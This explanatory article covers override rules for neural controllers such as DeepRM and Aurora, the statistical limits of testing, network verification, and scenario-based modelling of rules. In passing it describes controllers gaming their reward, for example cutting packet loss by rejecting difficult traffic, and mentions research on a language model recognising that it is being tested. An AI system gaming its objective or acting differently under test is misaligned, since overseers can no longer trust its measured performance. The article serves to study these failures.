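# Adding rules to neural networks after release, when failures appear only in use

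## Neural controllers, opacity and override rules

A neural controller is a neural network that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses the system's next action. Researchers have built them to pick the resolution of the next few seconds of a streamed video, to set the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, and to choose which job a data centre should run next. Engineers have also begun to use them in cars and unmanned aircraft. On many tasks they match or beat the hand-written programs they replace, but they also make unexpected mistakes, some of which appear only after release.

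When a neural network fails in use, engineers can retrain it, narrow the conditions in which the system may run, or leave the network unchanged and add an override rule that catches the bad choice and substitutes another. Override rules are common in ordinary software, but they are harder to write for a neural network because nobody can tell from inspecting the network what the rule has to guard against.

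### From inputs to an action

A deep neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps. Numbers that describe the situation enter at the input layer. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies them by its own weights, adds up the results (often with a constant) and passes the sum through a simple function. The most popular such function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) works through a toy network with two inputs, which does the same kind of arithmetic as a large network in far fewer steps. When both inputs equal 1, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which stays 4. Another neuron in that layer computes −5 + 1 + 2 = −2, which becomes 0. The second hidden layer turns 4 and 0 into 0 and 9, and the output is −18.

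A neural controller typically has one output neuron for each available action and selects the action with the highest score. Katz (2020), in *Guarded Deep Learning using Scenario-Based Modeling*, gives a small example with two inputs, x1 and x2, three hidden neurons, and two outputs, y1 and y2, one for each possible action. The input (1,0) produces the scores y1 = 1 and y2 = 0, so the controller selects y1. The input (0,1) produces y1 = 0 and y2 = 3, so it selects y2. The selected action changes the system's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. One odd decision can therefore lead the system into situations that its designers never tried.

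The controllers in the examples below learned their weights by reinforcement learning. The network tries out actions, often in simulation, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely. The reward is a number that the designers define, and it is the only way they specify what they want the network to do.

### Opacity and two other sources of surprise

Neural networks are opaque in the sense that people can observe what a network does but cannot readily work out from its weights why it does it, or what it will do on new inputs. An engineer can print every weight and repeat every multiplication. But unlike a hand-written program, which contains rules such as "if the queue is empty, wait", a network contains no description shorter than the arithmetic itself of which situations lead to which actions. Engineers cannot simply label each neuron either,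 because networks often seem to pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron, as Anthropic's interpretability researchers observe on their Transformer Circuits Thread.

DeepRM is a neural network that schedules jobs in a computing cluster. Some of its inputs help depict the cluster but seem to have no bearing on the decision. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) found that certain values of these inputs could make the network choose badly even when every other input stayed the same. An engineer reviewing the inputs would have had little reason to test them.

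Surprises have at least two causes besides opacity. One is an incomplete specification, where the designers reward something close to what they want but leave part of it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives examples from computer networking. A controller can raise average throughput while violating the limits on tail latency, the delay that the slowest few requests suffer, or it can reduce packet loss by rejecting difficult traffic. Such a controller succeeds as measured by its reward, and a fully readable program written to the same target could do the same.

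The other is a changed environment. Researchers train controllers for Internet traffic on synthetic networks inside an emulator and then expect them to work on real ones. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that this falls outside the standard guarantees in machine learning, which assume that training and operating conditions follow the same distribution. Training on the live network does not remove the problem, because routes change and new senders appear. A hand-written program can also fail this way if its author tuned it for conditions that no longer hold.

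Actual faults combine these causes. Pensieve is a neural controller that picks video resolutions. Eliyahu and colleagues found cases in which it would fetch every chunk of a short video after the first at the lowest resolution, although its inputs indicated that the connection could carry better. They suspect the cause is the reward, which penalises stalled playback heavily and gives too little credit for using the available bandwidth. If they are right, the fault came from the specification, but finding it took a mathematical search because nobody could see it in the weights. In general, opacity probably hides faults more than it causes them. A useful test of its role is to ask whether the fault would have survived in a program that its developers could read.

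### The DeepRM case

DeepRM is also the standard example of an override rule. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues built it in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to share out two resources, such as processor time and memory, among jobs that arrive one after another. The network takes as input the cluster's resource commitments over the next 20 timesteps, the needs and durations of the jobs in ten waiting slots, and a count of the jobs queuing behind those. It then either schedules the job in one of the ten slots or takes a "void" action, which Katz calls "pass", to schedule nothing more in this timestep. It has one hidden layer of 20 neurons, and its 89,451 parameters are very few by current standards but still far too many to read. In simulations with synthetic jobs, it performed about as well as standard scheduling methods, or better.

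The number of slots is fixed, but the number of waiting jobs varies, so some slots may be empty. The network still has outputs for the empty slots, and sometimes one of them gets the highest score. The network then assigns resources to a job that does not exist. According to Katz, DeepRM handles this with ordinary Python code in the module that calls the network and processes its answer. The code checks the current state and changes the choice to "pass" if the chosen job does not exist.

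The paper by Mao and colleagues helps explain the fault. Under its general rule, an invalid choice, such as a job too big for the space available, ends the timestep, just as a void action does. The rule also applies during training. If it covered empty slots too, choosing one had exactly the same consequences as passing, and the network had no incentive to learn the difference. If so, the designers had specified a scheduler with several ways to pass, which did little harm.

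The fix has a small drawback. Because "pass" ends the timestep, a real job in another slot must wait for the next timestep even if there is room for it now. A rule that chose the action with the network's next-highest score could have scheduled that job at once. Whoever writes an override rule must also choose a replacement for the bad action, and this choice can matter as much as recognising the bad action.

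### The override rule as a triple

Katz defines an override rule as a triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, where P is a condition on the network's inputs, Q is a condition on its outputs, and α is a replacement action. Whenever P and Q both hold, the system takes action α, regardless of the network's scores.

Take the small network from above and the rule

⟨x1 > 0 and x2 < x1, true, y2⟩.

On the input (1,0), the network scores y1 at 1 and y2 at 0, so on its own it would select y1. But P holds, because 1 is greater than 0 and 0 is less than 1, and Q is "true", so the rule applies whatever the scores are. The system therefore selects y2. On the input (0,1), x1 is not greater than 0, so the rule does not apply and the system keeps the network's choice of y2. If Q were instead y2 > 10, the rule would not apply to the input (1,0) either, because y2 scores 0 there, and the system would select y1.

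The DeepRM fix has the same form. It uses one triple per slot: P holds if the slot is empty, Q holds if that slot has the highest score, and α is "pass". Ten slots need ten triples, which can be written as one short loop.

The definition does not say how an engineer should choose P, which is the hard part when a fault is found in use. Suppose someone has seen the small network fail once, on the input (1,0). The condition "x1 > 0 and x2 < x1" covers that input and infinitely many others, such as (0.5, 0.2) and (100, −3). The network may be wrong on all of them, or it may be wrong only close to (1,0), in which case the rule would replace many good decisions with bad ones. A condition that matched only (1,0) would avoid this, but it would not correct the same mistake at (0.9, 0). In DeepRM the boundary is obvious, since a slot either holds a job or does not. Where it is not obvious, the engineer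 has to guess it from examples, because the weights do not show it.

Later designs keep the form of Katz's triple but relax it. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on controllers for mobile phone networks, pairs each test for a violation with a formula that corrects the proposed action, whereas the triple has a single replacement. It also applies its rules in a set order of priority, which determines what to do when two rules hold at once and require different actions, a case the triple alone doesn't cover.

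### Safety and liveness

Whether a rule works depends on the system's requirements, which come in two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the scheduler never gives resources to an absent job. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every waiting job eventually runs. A safety violation occurs at a definite moment, but a liveness violation requires the system to run forever without the good thing happening. Kazak and colleagues therefore look for liveness violations by searching for loops, which are sequences of states that return to an earlier state without passing through a good one.

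Eliyahu and colleagues found both kinds of violation in a retrained variant of Aurora, a neural controller for Internet sending rates. In one state, the network kept its rate unchanged despite heavy packet loss, when it should have slowed down, which violated a safety property. The network also violated a liveness property because it could enter a loop in which, under excellent conditions, it kept lowering its rate until it reached the minimum and then stayed there.

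Override rules are well suited to enforcing safety, but they can do so at the expense of liveness. A scheduler that always passes will never serve an absent job, but it will never serve a real one either. A rule like DeepRM's could cause a less obvious version of this failure. Suppose a cluster is idle, one job is waiting in slot 2, no new jobs are arriving, and the network gives its highest score to slot 3, which is empty. The rule changes the choice to "pass". Time moves on, but nothing in the cluster has changed, so the same inputs produce the same scores and the rule applies again. Every step is safe, so an engineer who checked only that absent jobs never received resources would not notice that the waiting job never runs. Some randomness in the choice of action would probably free the job eventually, and Eliyahu and colleagues mention this kind of escape as one reason designers keep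 randomness in their controllers.

### Katz's claim

Katz concludes from cases like DeepRM that, because networks are opaque, people will probably detect some undesirable behaviours only after deployment, and engineers will therefore have to add, extend and rework override rules throughout a system's life. Katz proposes writing each rule as a scenario, a small program that describes one wanted or forbidden behaviour and runs alongside the others. Katz supports the conclusion with argument and a few examples, but does not count how often undesirable behaviours are discovered late. The conclusion also combines three claims that could be true or false separately: that discovery comes late, that opacity is the reason, and that rules are the remedy.

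Showing that a fault was discovered only in use requires records of who found it, when, and how, such as the recall reports that robotaxi companies file. DeepRM is weak evidence of late discovery, because its designers had already included the rule for absent jobs in the code they published and had tested the system only in simulation. Katz correctly adds that other researchers found further undesirable behaviours after DeepRM's release, but Kazak and colleagues found these by mathematical analysis of the released network, not in use. The network could schedule nothing when half of the cluster was free and five small jobs were waiting, and it could attempt to schedule a job when the cluster was full. Each search took a few seconds on a laptop, so the designers could have run the tool before release if it had existed in 2016. Kazak and colleagues also caution that some of the systems they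 studied contain "sanity checks" that override the network, so a fault in the network need not be a fault in the whole system.

The claim that opacity is the reason failures appear late is harder to establish, because it compares networks with ordinary software, where people also find bugs late. Kazak and colleagues concede this but answer that programmers can limit the damage with code review, refactoring and modular design, none of which works on a network. That is a fair answer, but it does not show how many late failures a readable controller would have avoided. Katz's later wording puts somewhat less emphasis on opacity. Katz (2021), in *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Scenario-Based Guard Rules*, still calls networks opaque, but says the undesirable behaviour occurs in corner cases they had not met before, and *Enhancing Deep Learning with Scenario-Based Override Rules* (2023)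 also refers to unfamiliar input. Unfamiliar input causes trouble in readable programs too, so even a long list of failures found in use would not show that opacity caused them.

The case for rules as the remedy does not depend on either of the other claims, because a rule can also correct a fault that the designers found on the first day and understand completely. A rule should be judged by whether it stops the fault without breaking behaviour that used to be correct, and by whether retraining would have done better. Practitioners still use rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a safety layer among the usual parts of a deployable network controller, and Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, treat the controller as a black box and correct it from outside with logic rules. A single check for an empty slot is easy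 to understand, but such checks are unrestricted Python code in DeepRM, and Katz expects them to become hard to follow as they multiply and to hide part of the system's logic where other developers would not think to look. It may also become unclear which rule prevails when several apply.

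## Why testing and proof before release miss some failures

Before releasing a controller, engineers can test it on many inputs or try to prove that it never makes a particular mistake. Testing misses rare failures in any system, readable or not, because the rarer a failure is, the more tests it typically takes to find it. A proof can cover every input in a chosen range, but it rules out only the mistakes the engineers specify, and it relies on their model of the environment.

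### What a clean test proves

Suppose a controller fails with the same small probability p on every decision, and the decisions are independent of each other. The chance that it gets through n test decisions without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After a clean test, an engineer can ask how large p could be before such a clean run became a real surprise, meaning one that would happen only 5% of the time. That value of p solves the equation

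(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

A failure that occurs once in a million decisions has a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 9.5%, chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 test decisions, so most tests of that size would miss it. A fleet that makes ten million decisions a day would produce it about ten times a day. By the rule of three, a test of 100,000 decisions with no failures puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 3 in 100,000, which does not rule out 300 failures a day across the fleet. A 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once would take about three million test decisions, which the fleet makes in a little over seven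 hours.

The assumptions make the test look more informative than it is. A neural controller's successive decisions are not independent, because each action helps determine the next input. A test of 100,000 decisions from 100 simulated runs may therefore provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent trials. The test inputs must also resemble the inputs in use, and somebody has to recognise a wrong decision when it occurs.

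### Software that must almost never fail

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose failure can kill people and which may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. If its failure rate is constant, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running side by side, they would still wait 114 years. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in such a mission, so its chance of failing on any one input has to be below about 3 in 10^15.

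Even if engineers corrected each fault that testing revealed, reaching the target reliability would still take too long. Engineers use reliability growth models to estimate a program's current reliability from its history of failures and corrections. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on about 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

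A Bayesian calculation gives a similar result. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for some time without failing. That observer should give even odds that the program will run for the same time again without failing. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours therefore require a billion failure-free hours of observation first. Any greater confidence has to come from what the observer had good reason to believe before the test.

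Such reasons are hard to find. One possible reason is the track record of the method used to build the program. If the method succeeded on all n previous projects, and the observer again began with no opinion, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, so there is still a one in twelve chance that the new system misses its target. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

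Looking back on these arguments in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests. They reject some readers' interpretation that the arguments set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They also note that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers right or wrong is correct. This applies directly to neural controllers, which can make enormous numbers of decisions in simulation before anyone connects them to a real network or vehicle.

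### Test miles for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same kind of calculation to cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Other goals take longer, as the following figures from the paper show.

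| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, if the test is free of such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% below the human one (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

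The figures differ far more between columns than between rows. A developer can measure crashes and injuries in a large test programme, but deaths are too rare to measure this way. The last row assumes only a modest improvement on human drivers, and a larger one could be detected sooner.

Driverless cars have since driven similar distances. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, the company's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable roads. The total is close to the 275 million miles in the table, but it doesn't establish how the cars' death rate compares with that of human drivers. The figure in the table assumes a record with no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways, while Waymo excludes freeways from its human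 benchmark and counts deaths together with serious injuries. The miles also span several years and presumably many versions of the software. Most importantly for late discovery, the cars drove these miles in service, so the evidence became available only after release.

### Many rare failures are worse than one

The calculations so far treat failure as a single event with a single rate. But a system may have many kinds of failure, each very rare and with its own cause.

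Two controllers can each fail once in 10,000 decisions but have very different numbers of faults. One might have a single fault. In a test of 100,000 decisions, it would fail about ten times in the same way, and correcting that fault would stop the failures. The other might have 1,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in ten million decisions. It would also fail about ten times in the test, but probably in ten different ways. If the engineers corrected all ten faults perfectly, 990 would remain, and the failure rate would drop by 1%. In a fleet that makes ten million decisions a day, this controller would still fail about 990 times a day, each time in a way that the test did not reveal.

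Ordinary software can have such a long tail, according to data cited by Littlewood and Strigini. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters on one computer, but 10,000 computers running all year would hit it about twice. The same pattern explains why debugging yields less and less. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them prevents fewer failures. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate.

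A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that running the corrected program for a long time is the only apparent way to become confident that it has no new fault. The same applies to override rules, although a narrow rule can change the network's choice only where the rule's condition holds.

It is less clear whether neural controllers have a similar tail, because the 5,000-year figure comes from hand-written software. Hè and colleagues offer some evidence that they don't. They searched for conditions in which network controllers did much worse than they could have, and the worst cases clustered around a few recurring mistakes. One load balancer, for example, kept sending small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. If most failures come from a few such flaws, a small number of rules could prevent most of them. But a search that rewards large losses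 will keep finding the same large flaw, so it is poorly suited to counting small, scattered ones.

### Forecasting failures from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each decision was right or wrong. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a small test by measuring how close each case came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next. They measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the answer shows a specified bad behaviour. Even when every answer in a test was harmless, one query may have an elicitation probability of 1% and hundreds of others far less.

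The researchers then extrapolate with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect in use.

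An invented example shows what the line implies. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.03%, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1.8%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −8 and −4, so the logarithm halved when the number of queries grew tenfold. If the pattern holds, the logarithm will be about −2 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of 14%, and about −1 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of 37%. Anyone who happened on the right query could then easily produce a behaviour that looked almost impossible in the small test.

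Jones and colleagues tested the method on several versions of Anthropic's Claude, using queries that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the combinations of test size and deployment size they tried, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

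Most of these results concern the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword that indicated the behaviour, which is closer to real use. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

The method extends test results to larger deployments, and the experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. They did not cover a change in the kind of query, or controllers that always take the highest-scoring action. Such controllers have no elicitation probability because a given input always leads to the same choice. The margin between the two highest scores might work instead, but that would need its own experiments. Someone must also specify the behaviour before measuring it, so the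 method can show that a known failure will become common but can't reveal an unknown one.

Testers can also search for failures deliberately. Hè and colleagues argue that most random testing of network controllers is wasted on conditions in which all controllers do well or all do badly. A directed search avoids much of this waste, but it does not measure how often the failures will occur in use. Jones and colleagues point out that it can find failures too rare to matter and still miss others because it was aimed at the wrong place.

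### What a verifier can prove

A network verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a description of a bad output, and determines whether any input in the set produces that output. For DeepRM, the job scheduler, engineers might ask whether the network ever tries to start a job when the cluster is full. The verifier returns either an input for which this happens or a proof that no such input exists. Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, so the rule of three no longer limits what engineers can conclude.

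Each ReLU neuron either keeps its sum or outputs zero. Once the verifier has fixed which of the two each neuron does, the network reduces to a single linear formula, and standard methods can quickly check whether that formula can reach a bad value. The difficulty is that there can be a huge number of combinations. DeepRM's 20 hidden neurons allow up to 2^20, or about a million, and 300 neurons would allow up to about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier, that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method is therefore fast on every network, although many particular questions turn out to be easy.

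Verifiers therefore try to rule out many cases at once. Suppose a neuron computes x1 − x2, where x1 lies between 2 and 3 and x2 lies between 0 and 1. The result must lie between 1 and 3, so the verifier can ignore the case in which the neuron outputs zero. Carrying such ranges from layer to layer rules out cases for many neurons. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and repeats the process on each.

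This was enough to expose the faults that Kazak and colleagues found in DeepRM, and those that Eliyahu and colleagues found in the video controller Pensieve and the congestion controller Aurora. These networks are small, but Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) report in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that verifiers now handle realistic networks of the size used for control and perception in vehicles and other machines, including some that label every part of a camera image. They consider it impractical to verify a whole foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose network behind chatbots, partly because of its size. They also stress that nobody can state precisely what correct behaviour would be for such an open-ended system.

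A controller is harder to verify because its actions change its later inputs. A proof about one decision does not rule out a harmful sequence of decisions that each look acceptable. To verify the sequence, engineers need a mathematical model of the environment as well as the network. The verifier starts from a set of possible states, calculates every action the network could take in them and every state that could follow, and repeats. To keep the calculation manageable, it usually replaces these sets with larger, simpler ones that contain them. The excess can build up with each step until the set includes unsafe states that the real system would never reach.

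Whether proof before release works depends heavily on the environment. Zheng and colleagues cite proofs for an emergency braking system whose controller learned by reinforcement learning, and a few equations of motion describe a braking car fairly well. Hè and colleagues judge the same approach intractable for Sage, a neural controller for Internet sending rates. The model would have to include the network, the way Linux spaces out packets, the queues along the route and changes in the link over hundreds of round trips. Researchers have instead verified controllers of this kind in simplified models, so the proofs apply only to those models.

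That last gap exists for every proof about a physical system. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which can differ from the real ones. A bridge designer allows for such differences by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but software has no clear equivalent of extra strength. Verifiers are also limited to the questions people choose to ask. Someone had to ask whether Pensieve would ever pick the lowest resolution on a good connection before a verifier could find that it did. Probably no one had thought to ask about many of the failures found in use, and a faster verifier would not have helped with those.

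### What opacity adds

The arithmetic about testing applies whether or not a program is opaque. The papers from 1993 deal with programs that people wrote and could read, and Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of the difficulty to digital systems in general, in which a small change in input can cause a jump in output. We should therefore expect the late discoveries that Katz predicts for neural networks in almost any complex software. Opacity could add to the problem in several ways.

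Carefully reading ordinary software with a simple design gives an observer some reasons to trust it that don't depend on testing, but a neural network's weights give none. This matters in the Bayesian argument because strong confidence has to come from good reasons that the observer had before the test. The loss of this evidence may be modest, though, since Littlewood and Strigini doubt that good practice alone justifies very strong claims about complex programs.

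Opacity also makes it harder to choose test cases. The branches of an ordinary program divide its inputs into groups, and a tester can try each group. If the program treats every queue longer than ten in the same way, a test with 50 jobs is good evidence of what happens with 500. A ReLU network also divides its inputs into regions, one for each combination of active neurons, but there may be a vast number of them, and they need not match any situation an engineer could describe. Testers have tried to measure thoroughness by the share of neurons their tests activate, much as they measure the share of code that tests execute, but Zheng and colleagues cite studies in which raising that share did not necessarily reveal more faults. They prefer to count situations in terms of vehicles, pedestrians, roads and weather. This is more meaningful, but the categories are the engineer's, and the network's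 output may still vary sharply within one of them.

Finally, a fault in a neural network usually has no single location. Hè and colleagues describe a fast connection with occasional packet loss on which Sage achieved 94% less throughput than BBR, a hand-written controller. Further training on difficult conditions recovered only part of the lost throughput and made Sage slower on its normal benchmarks. They attribute this to all inputs sharing the same weights. This makes a failure found after release harder to correct, but does not explain why it was not found earlier.

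Better explanations of networks would reduce all of these difficulties, but at least one research group, a team at Google DeepMind, has given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move to methods that it can check against practical safety tasks. Nanda draws on Anthropic's work on whether its model Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, in which simply adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than complex methods.

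A controller with 20 hidden neurons may be easier to explain than a large language model such as Claude Sonnet. A full explanation is also less necessary, because engineers can use a verifier to check precise properties of a network that nobody understands. For larger controllers in environments that are hard to model, engineers still learn much of what the network will do by running it.

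## Formal models for adding rules one at a time

Because some failures appear only in use, engineers add override rules to a controller one at a time, often in response to unrelated failures and sometimes years apart. Each new rule has to work with all the earlier ones, which other people may have written.

### How rules in ordinary code interfere

DeepRM's rule changes the choice to "pass" when the network picks an empty slot. Suppose the developers later notice that jobs sometimes wait while the cluster is idle, so they add a rule that changes "pass" to the slot of a waiting job if that job would fit. The network then picks empty slot 3 while a job that would fit waits in slot 2. If the program applies the older rule first, the choice becomes "pass", and the newer rule then changes it to slot 2. If the program applies the newer rule first, that rule does nothing because the choice is slot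 3. The older rule then changes the choice to "pass", and the job keeps waiting.

Both rules do what their developers intended, but the result depends on which one comes first in the file. Ten rules can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. A developer who moves a few lines while tidying up can change how the cluster behaves without editing any rule.

The reason the job in slot 2 started is also hard to find, because it is in the module that processes the network's answer, not in the network or the scheduling code. A rule in unrestricted Python can read or change any variable, so a tool that looked for conflicts between rules would have to analyse the whole program.

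### Scenario-based modelling

Scenario-based modelling builds a program out of scenarios, which are small programs that each cover a single behaviour. Katz proposes writing override rules as scenarios. Scenarios interact only through events, such as "add hot water" or "schedule the job in slot 2", and a central execution mechanism selects the next event.

A scenario runs until it reaches a synchronisation point, where it pauses and declares which events it requests, which it blocks, and which it merely waits for. Once all scenarios have paused, the mechanism selects an event that at least one of them requests and none of them blocks. The scenarios that requested or waited for this event then continue to their next synchronisation point.

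Katz illustrates this with a water tank that has a hot tap and a cold tap. One scenario waits for the event "water low" and then requests "add hot" three times. Another waits for the same event and requests "add cold" three times. With only these two scenarios, the six additions can happen in any of 20 orders, including three hot ones in a row. A developer who wants a steady temperature can add a third scenario, Stability, which waits for "add hot" while blocking "add cold", then waits for "add cold" while blocking "add hot", and repeats. This leaves only one order, in which hot and cold alternate, without any edits to the other two scenarios.

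Formally, a scenario is a tuple ⟨Q, δ, q0, R, B⟩. Q is a set of states, one for each synchronisation point, and q0 is the initial state. R(q) and B(q) are the sets of events that the scenario requests and blocks in state q. The transition function δ gives the scenario's next state after each event. The tuple has no separate set for the events a scenario waits for, because δ already determines which events change its state. The Stability scenario has two states, h and c, and requests nothing in either. In h it blocks "add cold" and moves to c after "add hot", and in c it blocks "add hot" and moves back to h after "add cold".

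Two scenarios combine into a larger one whose state is a pair (q1, q2). When an event happens, each half of the pair changes according to its own transition function. The combined scenario requests everything that either part requests and blocks everything that either part blocks:

R(q1, q2) = R1(q1) ∪ R2(q2) and B(q1, q2) = B1(q1) ∪ B2(q2).

Any number of scenarios can combine this way. In a combined state q, the mechanism may select any event in R(q) − B(q). Just after "water low", for example, the tank's scenarios request {add hot, add cold} and block {add cold}, which leaves "add hot".

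The order of the scenarios in the program does not affect which events they allow, because a union does not depend on the order in which it is formed. A block also overrides any number of requests. This removes the ambiguity in the DeepRM example, but it also means that a scenario can block an event but cannot force one that another scenario blocks. If several events remain, the definition does not determine which one happens. In a neural controller, the network can choose among them.

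### The network as one more scenario

Katz represents the network as a scenario that waits for an input and then requests every possible output, so the other scenarios can rely on some output following the input. When the program runs, the mechanism evaluates the real network and selects the highest-scoring output that no scenario blocks. If the scenarios block every output, the system deadlocks and the program stops.

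Other scenarios may wait for inputs but not block them, and may block outputs but not request them. A rule can therefore remove options from the network but not add any. Since a network usually has infinitely many possible inputs, Katz lets events carry numbers, which a scenario can test to determine what to block. Several scenarios can also constrain the same number. If one requests a value of at least 5 and another blocks values of 7 or more, a constraint solver finds a value that satisfies both, such as 6.

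The override rule ⟨x1 > 0 and x2 < x1, true, y2⟩ becomes a scenario that waits for an input and tests the condition. If the condition holds, the scenario blocks y1, leaving only y2. In a network with more actions, a rule that forces one action has to block all the others. A milder rule blocks only the bad action and lets the network select from the rest.

Katz's scenario for DeepRM assumes a queue of five slots, with outputs y1 to y5 for the slots and y0 for "pass". Each time an input arrives, the scenario checks which slots are empty and blocks their outputs. It never blocks y0, so it cannot cause a deadlock by itself.

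Under the Python rule, a real job has to wait a timestep whenever the network picks an empty slot. Here, the choice with the next-highest score replaces the blocked one, so the job no longer has to wait, unless the network scores "pass" above it. However, the ranking comes from the same network that just made a mistake. Picking an empty slot is an isolated error that gives little reason to doubt the other scores, but if the network has misjudged the whole situation, its second choice may be poor too.

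A scenario can also make a controller change its output. Custard is a neural controller for Internet sending rates, and one concern is that it might settle on a low rate and never test whether the connection could carry more. After ten consecutive rounds with identical inputs and outputs, Katz's scenario blocks the repeated output for the eleventh round only, so the network must choose another. An alternative is to block the output with a small probability in every round. At 1% per round, the chance that an output goes unblocked for 500 rounds is below 1%, but this method will often block a good choice.

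The Custard rule is cruder than the requirement behind it, because it forces a different action, which could be an even lower rate. Katz notes that engineers might want to apply it only when conditions are good as well as steady. They would probably also have to treat nearly identical inputs as identical, because measured delays on a real network rarely repeat exactly ten times in a row.

### When two rules leave no action

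Rules that each work alone can deadlock when combined. Katz's example uses the small network with two actions. The rule above, here called the input rule, blocks y1 whenever x1 is positive and larger than x2. Another developer worries that the network might always choose y2, and adds a variety rule that blocks y2 once after three consecutive choices of y2. If the input is (2,1) every time, the input rule always blocks y1, so after three choices of y2 the variety rule blocks the only remaining action.

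| Evaluation | Input rule blocks | Variety rule blocks | Action left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y1 | nothing | y2 |
| 2 | y1 | nothing | y2 |
| 3 | y1 | nothing | y2 |
| 4 | y1 | y2 | none |

At the fourth evaluation the network's scenario requests {y1, y2} and the two rules block {y1, y2}, so R(q) − B(q) is empty and the program stops. Tests of either rule alone would not reveal this, because the input rule never blocks y2 and the variety rule never blocks y1. In ordinary code the program would keep running with the result of whichever rule ran last, and would violate the other requirement without warning. A deadlock is easier to notice, but a vehicle that stops choosing actions may be in more danger than one that chooses either y1 or y2, so engineers need to find deadlocks before release.

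Katz suggests running a verification query after adding each rule. A model checker, a program that explores the states a system can reach, searches the combined scenario for a deadlock, a state in which the rules block everything the network's scenario requests. The checker does not need the network's weights, because the network's scenario requests every output and so covers every choice that any network could make. If the checker finds no deadlock, that result should remain valid after engineers retrain the network, as long as its inputs and outputs keep their meaning. But the checker may report a deadlock that the actual network would never reach.

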